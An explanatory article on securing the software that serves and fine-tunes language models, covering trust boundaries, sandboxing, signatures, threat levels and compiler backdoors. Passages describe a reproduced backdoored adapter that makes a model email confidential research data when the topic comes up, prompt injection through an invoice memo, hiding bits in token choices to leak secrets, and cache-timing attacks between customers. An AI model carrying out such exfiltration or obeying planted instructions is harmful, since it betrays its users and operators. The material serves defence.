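# Securing the software that runs and fine-tunes language models: code signing, sandboxing and trust boundaries

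## What runs when a language model runs, and the older security ideas that apply

A large language model is a long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that arithmetic combining them with a stretch of text gives a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. To get an answer from the model, somebody has to run an inference engine, a program that loads the weights into memory, turns the user's text into numbers, does the arithmetic and turns the result back into text. Widely used open-source inference engines include vLLM, SGLang and llama.cpp. Usually a second program, the harness, assembles the text that the model receives, reads the output and carries out any actions specified in the output, such as searching a database or editing a file. Fine-tuning programs adjust the weights by training the model on new examples.

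Securing this software is mostly ordinary computer security, because an inference engine is a program with the usual kinds of bugs. eSecurity Planet's August 2026 report *DEF CON 34* lists ten vulnerabilities that researchers found in llama.cpp. Some let the program keep using memory it had already freed, others let it read or write past the end of a buffer, and two of the flaws in its server rated 9.2 on the ten-point CVSS severity scale. The unusual parts are the weights, which can exceed a terabyte and cost a great deal to produce, and the model's output, which nobody can specify in advance and which may follow instructions a stranger has planted in a document.

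Encryption does not remove the problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that inference needs full access to the weights, inputs and outputs because the processor multiplies and adds the actual values. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but it cannot yet handle models of this size. Some program on some machine therefore always holds the user's text and the weights in readable form, and the first step in securing them is to identify those programs.

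### One request, from the network to the GPU and back

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant which invoices are overdue. The request first reaches a gateway, a server that accepts outside connections, checks the caller's credentials and forwards the request to an address inside the network. Deployments need a gateway because the engine's own check may be incomplete. vLLM can require an API key (a secret string that identifies a caller), but according to vLLM's *Security*, it checks the key only on paths that begin with /v1. A caller without a key can still run the same model through /invocations or stop generation through /pause. *Security* therefore recommends a gateway that forwards only an explicit list of paths.

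Behind the gateway, the harness builds the prompt by joining the employee's question to the operator's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and a description of the available tools. It sends the prompt to the engine, where a template adds markers showing where each speaker's text begins. A tokeniser then cuts the text into tokens, fragments of a few characters each, and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary.

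The engine's scheduler decides which requests advance at each step. It also manages the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for tokens the model has already processed, so that the engine doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. Several users' requests normally advance together. For example, llama.cpp's *llama-server Development Documentation* describes a design in which the server fills one shared batch from all active requests.

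vLLM and llama.cpp divide this work differently, and the difference matters when something goes wrong. Under the scheme in vLLM's *Architecture Overview*, one process handles HTTP requests and tokenising, a second runs the scheduler and manages the cache, and one worker process per GPU loads the weights and does the arithmetic. A typical server with four GPUs runs six processes. One with eight GPUs, arranged as four copies of the model on two GPUs each, runs 17. llama.cpp in its default mode puts everything into a single process, where each HTTP request gets a thread that parses and tokenises it and one dedicated thread runs the model. Threads share all the memory of their process, so a memory error in llama.cpp's request parser can expose the weights and every conversation in progress. In vLLM the same error lands in a process that holds text but no weights.

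That advantage is smaller than it looks. The vLLM developers say they made the split for throughput and separation of concerns. Unless an operator adds restrictions, the processes generally run under one user account with the same access to files, so an attacker who controls the first process can open the weights file.

Each worker reaches its GPU through a driver, part of which runs inside the operating system's kernel. Data moves between the host's memory and the GPU's own. Large models are spread over many GPUs. In an example from vLLM, 16 GPUs each load roughly 50 gigabytes of a model with 405 billion weights, which takes up about 810 gigabytes in total. When the GPUs sit in several machines, intermediate results cross a network. The PyTorch library that vLLM uses for this sends messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere without checks, so operators have to isolate that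 network themselves.

The GPU computes a score for each entry in the vocabulary, the engine picks one token, and the loop repeats until the output is complete. A detokeniser turns the token numbers back into text. In the invoice example, the first output is a tool call, a short structured text that names a function and its arguments. This one requests a query of the accounts database for unpaid invoices past their due date. The harness recognises the format, runs the query with its own database credentials, adds the result to the prompt and sends everything through the engine again. The model can reach the database, or any other system, only through the harness.

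This makes the harness the most delicate part of the stack. *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, written by Chromium, the browser project behind Google Chrome, gives its developers a good working rule, which is to assume that anyone who controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. If a supplier writes an instruction into the memo line of an invoice that the model reads, the harness has to treat the next tool call as though the supplier had written it.

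The line between engine and harness is also not always clear. llama.cpp's server comes with a web interface that can run tools, including shell commands, once an operator enables them. By default, the interface asks the user to approve each call. Corona (2026) points out in a July 2026 vulnerability report that a user can turn off this approval prompt, and that an API key gives no protection when the targeted user's interface already has the key.

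| Part | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Requests, callers' credentials | Forwarded requests, replies, access logs |
| Harness | Conversations, standing instructions, tool credentials, tool results | Prompts, tool calls, stored conversations |
| Tokeniser and detokeniser | Prompt and output text, vocabulary file | Token numbers, output text |
| Inference engine | Weights, adapters, the tokens of all active requests | KV cache, output tokens |
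| GPU driver | Everything that passes to or from the GPU, and kernel memory | GPU memory, kernel memory |
| GPU | Weights, KV cache, intermediate results | Scores for the next token |
| Tool | Its arguments, and whatever its account can open | Files, databases or network services that its account can change |

### A fine-tuning job

A fine-tuning job has fewer parts and no contact with users. It starts from base weights, which are often downloaded, and a dataset of examples, often conversations with the desired answers. The training code runs batches of examples through the model, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. It periodically saves its state in a checkpoint so that the job can resume after a crash.

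Fine-tuning produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of extra weights that leaves the base model unchanged. The usual kind of adapter, LoRA, stores two small matrices, B and A, for a weight matrix W, and the engine computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, together they hold 131,072, less than one per cent as many. One engine can therefore serve several adapters with a single base model. llama.cpp does this, but it batches requests together only if they use the same adapter.

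The training code reads the base weights and the dataset, which may contain customer records, and writes files that the serving engine later loads. The last step, promotion, copies the finished weights or adapter to where the engine loads them from. Whoever controls promotion controls what users get, without having to change the serving code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that before promotion the weights normally exist unencrypted in places such as the owner's own storage, so theft from the training side defeats any protection on the serving side.

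### The reference monitor

Shared computers raised a similar worry half a century ago, that an authorized user might run a hostile program. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to work on one computer at the same time. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported for an expert panel that the commercial systems of the day could not support this because their designers had planned for accidents but not deliberate attacks.

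The panel's remedy was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use another program, data or a device against a list of what the program's user may do. The list is a matrix with the active parties (subjects) down the side, the things they use (objects) across the top, and permissions such as read, write and execute in the cells. The table of serving components is a rough version of this matrix.

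Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, or an attacker will alter it. It must always be invoked, because any programs that escape the check become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works. A failed attack on the system can't replace that analysis, because after one, Anderson wrote, all anyone can say is that the system's security is unknown.

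The study applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell machines. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own memory, but most of the operating system worked on the user's behalf with that check suspended, which violated the second requirement. The operating system itself could not serve as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to verify, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

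llama.cpp is bigger. Debian's package of it, by the count shown beside llama.cpp's developer notes, contains about 354,000 lines of C++ and 51,000 of C, and one line usually compiles to several instructions, though no single installation uses all of that code. An engine of this size cannot serve as its own reference monitor. The checks have to sit outside it, in something smaller or at least better examined, and the Linux kernel, with its tens of millions of lines, meets only the second description.

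Engines most visibly break the second requirement. For example, vLLM's key check leaves /invocations open. OSV's *CVE-2026-27893* (2026) records a subtler case. Some models come with their own Python code, and operators can set vLLM not to run it. From version 0.10.1 until the fix in 0.18.0, two of vLLM's model files hardcoded permission to run such code, so the operator's setting had no effect on parts of those models.

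A monitor can check whether the harness may open the accounts database, but even a perfect one cannot determine whether the employee's question or a sentence planted in an invoice led to the query, because the harness sends the request in either case.

### The confinement problem

A reference monitor stops programs from accessing data they are not authorized to use. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who deliberately gives confidential data to a service and wants to be sure that the service does not pass it on. Anyone who uses a hosted model is in this position. Lampson observed that wrong answers reveal when a service does its job badly, but a service that leaks data generally leaves no evidence.

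Lampson sorted possible leaks by channel. Storage channels are files or other stored state that the service writes and an accomplice reads. Legitimate channels are outputs the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, where a dishonest program can encode some bits of the customer's data. Covert channels are not meant to carry information. For example, a service can compute heavily to signal a 1 and idle to signal a 0, while another program on the same machine detects the slowdown.

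Forbidding the service to call any other program would stop all this, but Lampson thought that rule impractical. A workable rule requires any program that a confined program calls to be either trusted or confined too. The caller must also determine what the confined program sends through legitimate and covert channels. If that takes too many resources, the fallback is to limit how many bits the channels can carry.

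The fallback suits language models rather well, though it protects weights far better than small secrets. An engine in a sealed box still has one legitimate channel, its answers. If a compromised engine hides one bit in every token by choosing between two equally good words, a 500-token answer carries 500 hidden bits, enough for a 256-bit encryption key. Copying out an 810-gigabyte model this way would take about 6.5 trillion tokens. Even at 17 bits per token, roughly the most that a vocabulary of 130,000 entries allows, it would take about 380 billion.

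Lampson also required that a confined program keep no memory from one call to the next. Engines break this rule. For some types of model, llama.cpp keeps snapshots of the KV cache so that a later request with the same opening can skip part of the computation. If strangers share such a cache, one of them can learn from a quick reply that someone else recently sent the same opening.

### Design principles and the trusted computing base

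*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) presents eight design principles drawn from the experience of that period. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, explains the reasoning behind each. Six of the principles apply directly to model-serving software.

Least privilege means giving every program and user only the privileges their job requires. This limits the damage from a mistake and shortens the list of programs to examine after a misuse. In the invoice example, the database account should be able to read invoices but change nothing. Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different parties, so that no single accident or deception is enough to breach the protection. The promotion of new weights is an obvious place to use it.

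Fail-safe defaults means granting access only by explicit permission. This makes mistakes easier to notice. An error in a rule that permits access tends to block a legitimate request, and the person blocked complains, while an error in a rule that forbids access tends to let something through, which nobody notices in normal use. A gateway that lists the permitted paths follows this principle. Complete mediation is Anderson's second requirement, with the reminder that it also covers start-up, recovery and maintenance.

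Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple enough to check by reading the code line by line. Such reading is necessary because ordinary users do not try forbidden routes, so ordinary use does not expose holes in the access checks. Least common mechanism means minimising the machinery that several users share and depend on, since each shared part is a possible path between them. Shared batches and caches are examples of such machinery, and because GPUs are expensive, every operator has an incentive to share more.

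Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, judged that two of these principles, least privilege and separation of privilege, had become standard practice, while simplicity and complete mediation had not been widely adopted. vLLM's key check and llama.cpp's line count suggest that this is still true.

The US Department of Defense turned this line of thought into a standard for evaluating computer systems, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, or Orange Book. The department published it in August 1983 and adopted it with a few changes as a formal standard in December 1985 (Elliot and Baker, *The Rainbow Books*). The Orange Book's most durable term is the trusted computing base, which means all the hardware, firmware and software that enforce a security policy. Anything outside the base can fail or turn hostile without breaking the policy.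 The term was partly a concession to the many real systems that had no small monitor at their centre. Evaluators needed a name for whatever enforced the policy, even if that was a whole operating system.

What belongs in the trusted computing base depends on the policy. If the policy is that the weights never leave the machine, the base includes the engine, the kernel, the GPU driver and the firmware beneath them. If the policy is that no customer sees another's text, the base also includes the harness. The operator's settings belong in the base too, because a sound mechanism with the wrong permissions enforces the wrong policy. A smaller base is better, and the best reason to build a sandbox is that it can shrink the base. A sandbox that stops the engine from opening network connections largely removes the engine from the base for the first policy.

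### Digests and signatures

None of this helps if the wrong program is running. A digest is a short value of fixed length that a program computes from a file, so that two people can compare files by comparing digests. A toy version adds up each letter's place in the alphabet, divides the total by 33 and keeps the remainder. MODEL adds up to 49, which leaves 16, and MODEM adds up to 50, which leaves 17. An attacker could easily defeat this version, since MEDOL also gives 16. A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 yields 256 bits, about half of which flip when a single bit of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same result. Under llama.cpp's security policy, which Gerganov (2025) amended in *security : add note about RPC and server functionality*, users who cannot isolate their models should compare the digest of every downloaded file with a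 known-good value. That value has to come from somewhere safe, because an attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and the digest beside it.

A digital signature deals with that by tying the digest to a key. The signer keeps a private key and publishes a matching public one. In a toy version of the RSA method, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign MODEL, the signer raises its digest, 16, to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 25. Anyone can check this by raising 25 to the third power and dividing by 33. The remainder is 16, which matches the digest of MODEL but not that of MODEM. A forger would need the 7, and finding it requires the factors of 33. Factoring 33 is trivial, but no existing computer can factor a well-chosen number of more than 600 digits. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key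 approved exactly this digest, but not that the software is harmless or that the person was authorized to use the key.

### Processes, containers and virtual machines

If the intended software has a bug, security depends on how well that software is isolated. A process is a running program with its own memory, which the kernel and the processor's memory hardware keep separate from the memory of other processes. By default, it can still open any file its user account can open and connect to the network.

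A container is a group of processes to which the kernel gives a restricted view of the machine, with a separate file tree, process list and network interface. The kernel usually also limits their memory and processor time. All the containers on a machine share the same kernel, which makes it a very large "common mechanism" in the 1975 sense of something that many users share and depend on. One exploitable kernel bug can therefore give an attacker access to every container.

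A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware. A program beneath it, the hypervisor, uses processor features to limit each virtual machine to its share of real memory. An attacker who takes over the inner kernel must still get past the hypervisor. The approach is as old as the reference monitor. Anderson proposed it as one of two ways to build a secure shared system and cited the existing CP-67 and VM/370 systems as examples. GPUs complicate both containers and virtual machines, because a program in a container needs access to the host's GPU driver, and a virtual machine usually needs a GPU, or a slice of one, assigned to it.

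llama.cpp's *SECURITY.md* advises users to run models in an isolated environment and, if they cannot, not to use the llama.cpp server.

### Three questions

Anyone who secures or audits a deployment has three questions to settle, in order. The first is whether this is the software that its operators meant to run. Digests and signatures can answer that, provided that somebody built the right software in the first place. The second is what the software can do if it misbehaves, which matters even when the software is genuine, because the genuine llama.cpp had ten vulnerabilities. The third is how anyone else would know. A user who sends a prompt to a distant server sees only the text that comes back, so to believe anything about the machine behind it, the user needs either trust in the operator or independent evidence, such as attestation, a statement signed by the hardware about which software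 it started.

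## Choosing what to trust and which attackers to defend against

The user of a remote server has to trust whoever runs it. So does a company that puts its model's weights on a cloud provider's machines, and the cloud provider in turn runs programs that outsiders wrote. Before choosing any tool, whoever secures a deployment should list the parties, what each wants to protect, and from whom. That list determines the trust boundary, the line where data and requests need checking because the two sides do not trust each other equally.

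### What each party wants protected

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three parties. The model owner wants to hide the model's weights and architecture from the other two. The data owner, usually the user or the user's employer, wants to hide the prompts and answers. The service provider supplies the computers and wants to assure the other two that it cannot see this information. Each party treats the others as attackers, even friendly ones, because a thief who breaks into the provider gains whatever access the provider had.

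Most deployments involve more people than that. Software suppliers write the engine, its libraries and the GPU driver, and a flaw or back door from one supplier can reach all its customers at once. Tenants are customers who share the same servers, and each wants its prompts and adapters hidden from the others. Insiders are employees of any of these organisations whose jobs give them access, and someone with an insider's stolen password can do whatever that insider could.

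NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what each party is relied on to do and what it must never get. The operator of the machines must never get the weights, the keys or the contents of protected memory, but everyone relies on it to keep the service running, since it can always switch the machines off. NVIDIA's hardware protection shields a machine from outsiders, but the document also names dangers inside the machine that this protection does not stop, including a malicious software image from the model provider, a vulnerable engine, and an application that writes users' prompts to its logs.

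Cohere's *Security Model*, which covers one of the AI company's hosted services, is a good example of a fully defined trust boundary. The service runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the machine that the hardware shields from the machine's operator. The inference server is inside the boundary, along with prompts and answers during processing. The host's operating system, the network, the cloud provider and Cohere's staff are outside. The document lists what customers still have to trust, such as the processor and GPU, the software build process and their own computers. It also lists the remaining risks, which include physical attacks on the chips and eavesdroppers observing the timing and size of messages. Customers can dispute specific items on such a list. For example, some of the firmware they have to trust is closed source, so they cannot inspect it.

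### How capable an attacker to plan for

Even when defenders know who the parties are, they don't know how hard anyone will try to break in. The US research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for *Securing AI Model Weights* and defined five security levels, each by the attacker it should withstand. From level 3 upwards, RAND also calls for independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

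| Level | Attacker it is meant to withstand | Examples | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Individual hackers, capable groups on low-priority targets | Not specified |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | 2 |
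| SL4 | Leading state hacking organisations in their standard operations | Intelligence agencies that can run over 100 such operations a year | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations such a state puts first | 8 |

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about levels 4 and 5. Some thought level 3 measures would stop anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state, so the upper levels are informed guesses. RAND judged level 5 unreachable in 2024. A year later, Nevo, the report's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states. Nevo also expected AI models to strengthen attackers with few resources. That blurs the scale, because RAND sorted attackers by resources and skill,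 and the opportunistic hacker of late 2026 is probably more dangerous than the one RAND had in mind.

The levels cover only the theft of weights, so a deployment could meet level 4 and still let one customer read another's prompts. RAND also left out tampering, outages, and models whose weights are already public. A later RAND report extends the scheme to the know-how behind AI progress.

RAND's software requirements up to level 3 are mostly good practice. Staff use the weights only through interfaces that make copying difficult, and two people approve any change to sensitive code. One suggested interface lets researchers run any code on a server that can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour, so it would take about 285 years to send out a terabyte of weights.

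Level 4 is much stricter. The key that encrypts the weights originates inside a TEE and never leaves it. The TEE runs only code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed. That code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs the model's response, and it must have no way to output the weights or the key. Level 5 allows the weights to be kept either on a completely isolated network or in a TEE that holds the weights themselves, not just their key, and offers only inference and restricted fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is restricted because a user with free control over the training objective could use the results to reconstruct the weights.

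Auditing is probably the hardest of these requirements. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict review because they depend on so much other software. A level 4 system would therefore need either a new engine or a very large clean-up of an existing one. RAND also wants the TEE to resist physical attack, but NVIDIA and Cohere both list physical attack as a remaining risk, so neither design meets that level 4 requirement.

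### Whether the model itself is trusted

A valid signature on the weights shows who released them and that they are unchanged, but not how the model behaves.

Red Hat (2026), a software company, reproduced an attack that illustrates the gap. It trained a 35-megabyte adapter for a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on 270 example conversations, which took about six minutes on a consumer GPU. In 130 of the examples, the user mentions confidential drug research, and the model emails the details to an outside address before giving a normal reply. The other 140 show proper behaviour, including ordinary emails to colleagues. The base model handled all four test prompts properly. With the adapter loaded, the model handled the two harmless prompts properly but sent out the data on the two confidential ones, using a dummy email tool that only wrote to a file. Because the topic of the conversation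 triggers the attack, a scanner can't find it by searching for a secret trigger phrase.

Four prompts to a tiny model are little evidence of how reliably the attack would work on a large one. But they show that an intact, well-formed adapter file can carry the attack, and whoever made the file could have signed it. Most of the defences that Red Hat recommends, some of which it sells, control who may load an adapter, so they would not stop this attack if somebody had approved the adapter. Red Hat also recommends testing adapters on confidential-looking prompts, which would work if the testers thought of the right topic. A simpler defence is to let the email tool send messages only to known recipients.

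The case for treating all output as untrusted starts from Chromium's rule that whoever controls any part of a model's input controls all of its output. Chromium concludes that a model cannot make hostile data safe, for example by summarising a hostile web page. It also concludes that any program that reads the output must either do so in a sandbox, an environment that limits what the program can reach, or accept only simple types such as a list of numbers. Whoever trained any part of the weights may also control the output, as the adapter attack showed, because there the user was honest and the prompt was clean. llama.cpp's *Security Policy* also warns that no reliable method exists for detecting a malicious model.

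The drawback of this position is that something outside the model has to check every tool call, and such checks are crude. The harness can confirm that an email is going to a colleague but not that the email is sensible. A person who approves each action can catch more, at least until the requests come too fast to read, but the assistant then spends much of its time waiting for approval.

The case for delegating authority to an assistant is that without it, the assistant can only write text. Chromium's developers accept part of this case. If Chrome can verify where a model came from, they assume the model is as safe as Chrome's other code, and they decide where to run it based on what it does and how safe its data is. They can still distrust the model's output. An image decoder can likewise be sound code from a good source and still display any picture a stranger sends, but it can't send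 email, as an assistant with an email account could.

Companies already give authority to employees who can be fooled, and they limit the possible loss. Similarly, a company might let an AI support assistant issue refunds of up to $50 without approval. An attacker who finds a prompt that always works will use it repeatedly, so the company also needs a daily cap. A cap of 100 refunds limits the loss to $5,000 a day. The harness has to enforce both limits, because a prompt can get the model to ignore any limit in its instructions. This approach works less well for secrets, since a single disclosure may cause the whole loss.

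The sensible design loads only verified weights into the engine, treats the model's output as untrusted, and gives the model no power that would be dangerous in the hands of the least trusted person whose text or training data has reached it. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email should therefore lose the ability to send messages unsupervised, even though users will find this inconvenient.

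### An example with a code tool and customer adapters

Suppose a company rents GPU machines, downloads an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) and serves it with vLLM to 20 business customers. The model can write Python programs that a tool then runs, and each customer can upload adapters.

Anyone can download the base weights, so stealing them is pointless, but tampering with them would harm every customer. The prompts and adapters are secret. Limiting connection speed does little to protect the adapters, because a 35-megabyte file could be copied out in under four days even at RAND's limit of 400 kilobytes an hour. The company decides to plan for criminals and insiders, the attackers at RAND's level 3, and makes a table of every point where something crosses a trust boundary.

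| Crossing point | What crosses | Who controls it | Check required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer to gateway | Prompts, settings, cache identifiers | The customer, or a thief with the customer's key | Verify the caller, forward only listed paths, cap sizes, keep each customer's cache identifiers separate |
| Website to engine | Images and audio that a prompt links to | The customer and the website's owner | Fetch only from listed domains, refuse redirects, cap sizes |
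| Model repository to company | Base weights, tokeniser, template, sometimes code | The publisher, or a thief with its account | Compare digests and signatures with approved values, refuse bundled code |
| Software supplier to company | Engine, libraries, plugins, driver | The supplier, or an intruder in its systems | Install only approved, signed versions |
| Customer to adapter store | Adapter files | The customer and whoever supplied the training data | Check the format in a sandbox, record the digest, test behaviour, restrict use to that customer |
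| Adapter store to engine | Adapters, commands to load them | Administrators | Load approved adapters at start-up, block loading commands from everyone else |
| Harness to engine | Prompt text | Everyone whose text is in the prompt | Cap length, give the engine no credentials or network access it can do without |
| Engine to harness | Answers, tool calls | Everyone whose text is in the prompt, and whoever trained the weights or adapter | Parse strictly, check each call against the customer's permissions |
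| Harness to code tool | Python programs | Anyone who can influence the model's output | Run each session in a fresh sandbox without credentials |
| Code tool to network | Any traffic | Anyone who can influence the model's output | Block by default |
| Code tool to harness | Results, files | Anyone who can influence the program or its data | Cap sizes, treat as untrusted text |
| Harness to customer | Answers, files | Anyone who can influence the model's output | Strip scripts and other active content before display |
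| Customer to customer, through a shared engine | Response times, cached results | Every customer on that engine | Run separate engines, or at least separate the caches |
| GPU machine to GPU machine | Intermediate results, cache contents, commands | Anyone who can reach that network | Isolate the network, test the firewall from outside |
| Disk cache to engine | Compiled code | Anyone who can write to the directory | Let only the engine's account write there |
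| Staff to any component | Settings, updates, new weights | Employees, or thieves with their credentials | Require two people's approval, log every change |
| Any component to logs | Prompts, answers, errors | Customers and the application's developers | Record little, delete early, restrict who can read |
| Cloud host to company's machines | Memory, disks, power | The cloud provider | Rely on a contract, or on a TEE with attestation |

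Even the danger in the row for plain prompt text is real. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by Cyera, the security company that found the ten llama.cpp flaws, examined code that an attacker can reach through prompts, model files or the timing of requests.

The adapter rows depend on a vLLM setting that is off by default. Turning it on lets callers load adapters into a running server, which vLLM's documentation calls "not a secure operation". Red Hat points out that an attacker can then load an adapter, use it and remove it with only three requests. NVIDIA likewise tells users of its Dynamo serving software to keep the loading interface away from untrusted clients. The gateway also matters here because vLLM's key check does not cover /update_weights, a path that changes the model's weights.

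Crossings can also connect in ways that a table doesn't show. vLLM's demonstration code tool runs the model's programs in a container that has network access by default. A sentence in a stranger's uploaded document could lead the model to write a program that reaches a network that looked purely internal. The program could contact the cloud's metadata service, which often provides credentials, or the unprotected ports through which the GPU machines coordinate.

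Separating customers costs the most. Customers who share an engine's cache can learn about each other's prompts, because a reply comes faster when the prompt's opening is already cached. vLLM's documentation cites research in which timing the replies to guessed eight-token openings scored 0.99 at detecting matches, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A cache salt, a secret value that keeps one customer's cache entries from matching another's, blocks this attack. Full separation needs an engine per customer. If the model takes 16 GPUs, 20 customers would need 320 instead of 16, so the company will probably share engines, salt the caches and offer private engines at a higher price.

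### Who is responsible for isolation

The engines' developers leave this decision to whoever deploys them. vLLM's documentation states that the engine does not isolate tenants that share a server process and that cache salts are no substitute for isolation. llama.cpp's policy makes users responsible for preventing models that share memory from accessing each other's data. In January 2026, llama.cpp's developers narrowed what they count as a vulnerability. The policy now excludes the web interface, experimental features and bugs that only let an attacker take the server offline.

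This is a reasonable position, since llama.cpp's maintainers are volunteers and cannot know whether an installation serves one person on a laptop or a thousand strangers. But it means that installing patches promptly is not enough, because some flaws will never be fixed. One such flaw, listed in the public vulnerability database OSV as *PYSEC-2026-2017*, let attackers run code on vLLM clusters. vLLM's developers chose not to fix it because the fix was invasive and the flaw affected only an old engine that was off by default. They told users to secure their networks instead.

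Following the documentation is not always enough either. vLLM has a setting that is meant to restrict one cache-transfer service to a private network address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the underlying PyTorch library listened on every network interface regardless, and an attacker who could reach the service could take over the server. OSV's *CVE-2026-48746* (2026) describes a way to bypass vLLM's API key that worked from version 0.3.0 until the fix in 0.22.0. In both cases, a correctly configured server was exposed unless a separate firewall or gateway blocked the attacker.

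In practice, whoever runs the engine is responsible for isolation, regardless of who must pay for a breach under a contract. In the example, the company runs the engine, so it should assign a named person to each row of its table. If it bought access to a hosted model instead, the host would run the engine, and the company would need to ask whether its requests share a server process with anyone else's.

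## Building the software and certifying what it does

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler translates it into machine code, which the processor runs. A company that reads vLLM's source code and then installs a ready-made package hasn't reviewed what it installed. Somebody could have added a back door on the machine that built the package or through the account that uploaded it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that who builds the software matters even if nobody breaks in. If the model's owner builds the program that handles prompts, users can't rule out that the owner added a way to read them. If the cloud provider builds it, the owner can't rule out that the provider added a way to read the weights.

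A company can avoid the ready-made package by compiling the source itself, but then it has to trust the compiler.

### Thompson's compiler

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed how a compiler can insert a back door that appears in no source code. The attack starts from a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. Such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra text.

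Thompson combined this with an odd property of compilers written in the language they compile. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab character. A compiler that doesn't recognize \v can't compile source code that uses it, so the programmer first writes the character's number, 11, in the compiler's source code, then compiles and installs the result. After that, the programmer can replace the 11 with \v, and the new compiler will translate it correctly. The number now exists only in the compiled program, or binary.

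Thompson changed the compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it inserted code that accepted an extra password. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one that made the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiled its own source. He compiled this version once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. From then on, the installed compiler put the back door into the login program and both changes into any new compiler, even though the source of both programs was clean.

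*Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023) recounts how Russ Cox obtained the original code for Ken Thompson's compiler backdoor from Thompson and ran it on an emulated 1970s Unix system. The attack consists of only 99 lines of C and a 20-line script, and it enlarged the compiler from 10,724 bytes to 12,918. Thompson had once let another group pick up the corrupted compiler, and they noticed something wrong only because a bug made it grow when it compiled itself.

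Real attackers have mostly used cruder methods. In 2015, they persuaded developers to use a tampered copy of Xcode, Apple's programming tool, which put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone apps. Reading the apps' source code would not have revealed it either. An attacker could compromise an inference engine in the same way by tampering with a program it depends on, such as a C++ compiler, NVIDIA's compiler for GPU code or the Python interpreter.

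### Compiling the compiler twice

The standard reply to Thompson is diverse double-compiling. The idea is Henry Spencer's, and Wheeler develops and defends it in *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Suppose A is the suspect compiler, s is its source code, and T is an unrelated compiler for the same language. In the simplest case, where A compiled itself, the check has three steps.

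1. Compile s with T, which gives a new compiler, B. As files, A and B will look quite different, because different compilers produce different machine code. But if A is honest, both are translations of the same source, so they should behave identically.
2. Compile s with B, which gives C.
3. Compare C with A. An honest A is what s produces when a compiler that behaves like A compiles it, so the two files should match bit for bit.

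If A contains a back door that is missing from s, then B and C both lack it, and the comparison fails. To escape detection, the attacker would have to corrupt T in a matching way, but the defender can choose T after the attack.

The method assumes that T can compile s and is free of any trick that affects this particular job, though T may be slow or even malicious in other ways. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input. The machine and the comparison program must also be trustworthy. Wheeler tested the method on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and one that was deliberately corrupted. The developers of GNU Mes, a small compiler for building an operating system from source, later got identical results on three Linux distributions with three versions of GCC. Wheeler considers this limited evidence because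 the versions are closely related.

A match proves only that the source describes the binary, so somebody still has to read the source. Outsiders cannot run the check on ptxas, the program that performs the last step in compiling GPU code, because NVIDIA does not publish its source. Most operators will never run the check, and they can reasonably leave it to the people who maintain compilers and Linux distributions, because attackers have much easier ways in.

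### Three routes from source to binary

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list three ways to show that a finished program matches its source. The best is a reproducible build, in which anyone who builds the same source with the same tools gets a bit-for-bit identical result. One party builds and publishes the program, and the others build it too, compare digests, and can then discard their copies. To go undetected, an attacker would have to corrupt every party's build in the same way.

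Without a reproducible build, an analyst can compare the binary with the source using tools such as BinDiff, which matches similar functions in two compiled programs. This is slow and gives much weaker assurance than a reproducible build. No general method can decide whether two different programs behave identically, and a back door can be as small as one altered comparison.

The remaining option is to use a binary from a third party that publishes its evidence, such as the results of independent rebuilds. This suits companies that can't maintain their own build system, but somebody has to check that the evidence is real. People often assume that someone else in the community has already done so.

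### Assembling an inference image

An inference server normally reaches production as an image, a file that holds the program and everything it needs to run. Building the image takes three steps, all of which have to be reproducible.

1. A compiler turns the engine's C++ and GPU code into binaries. Python code can skip this step.
2. A container builder combines these binaries with the Python interpreter, the libraries and a basic file system.
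3. If the server will run in a TEE, a packaging tool turns the container into a machine image or signs its measurements, the digests that the hardware will later report.

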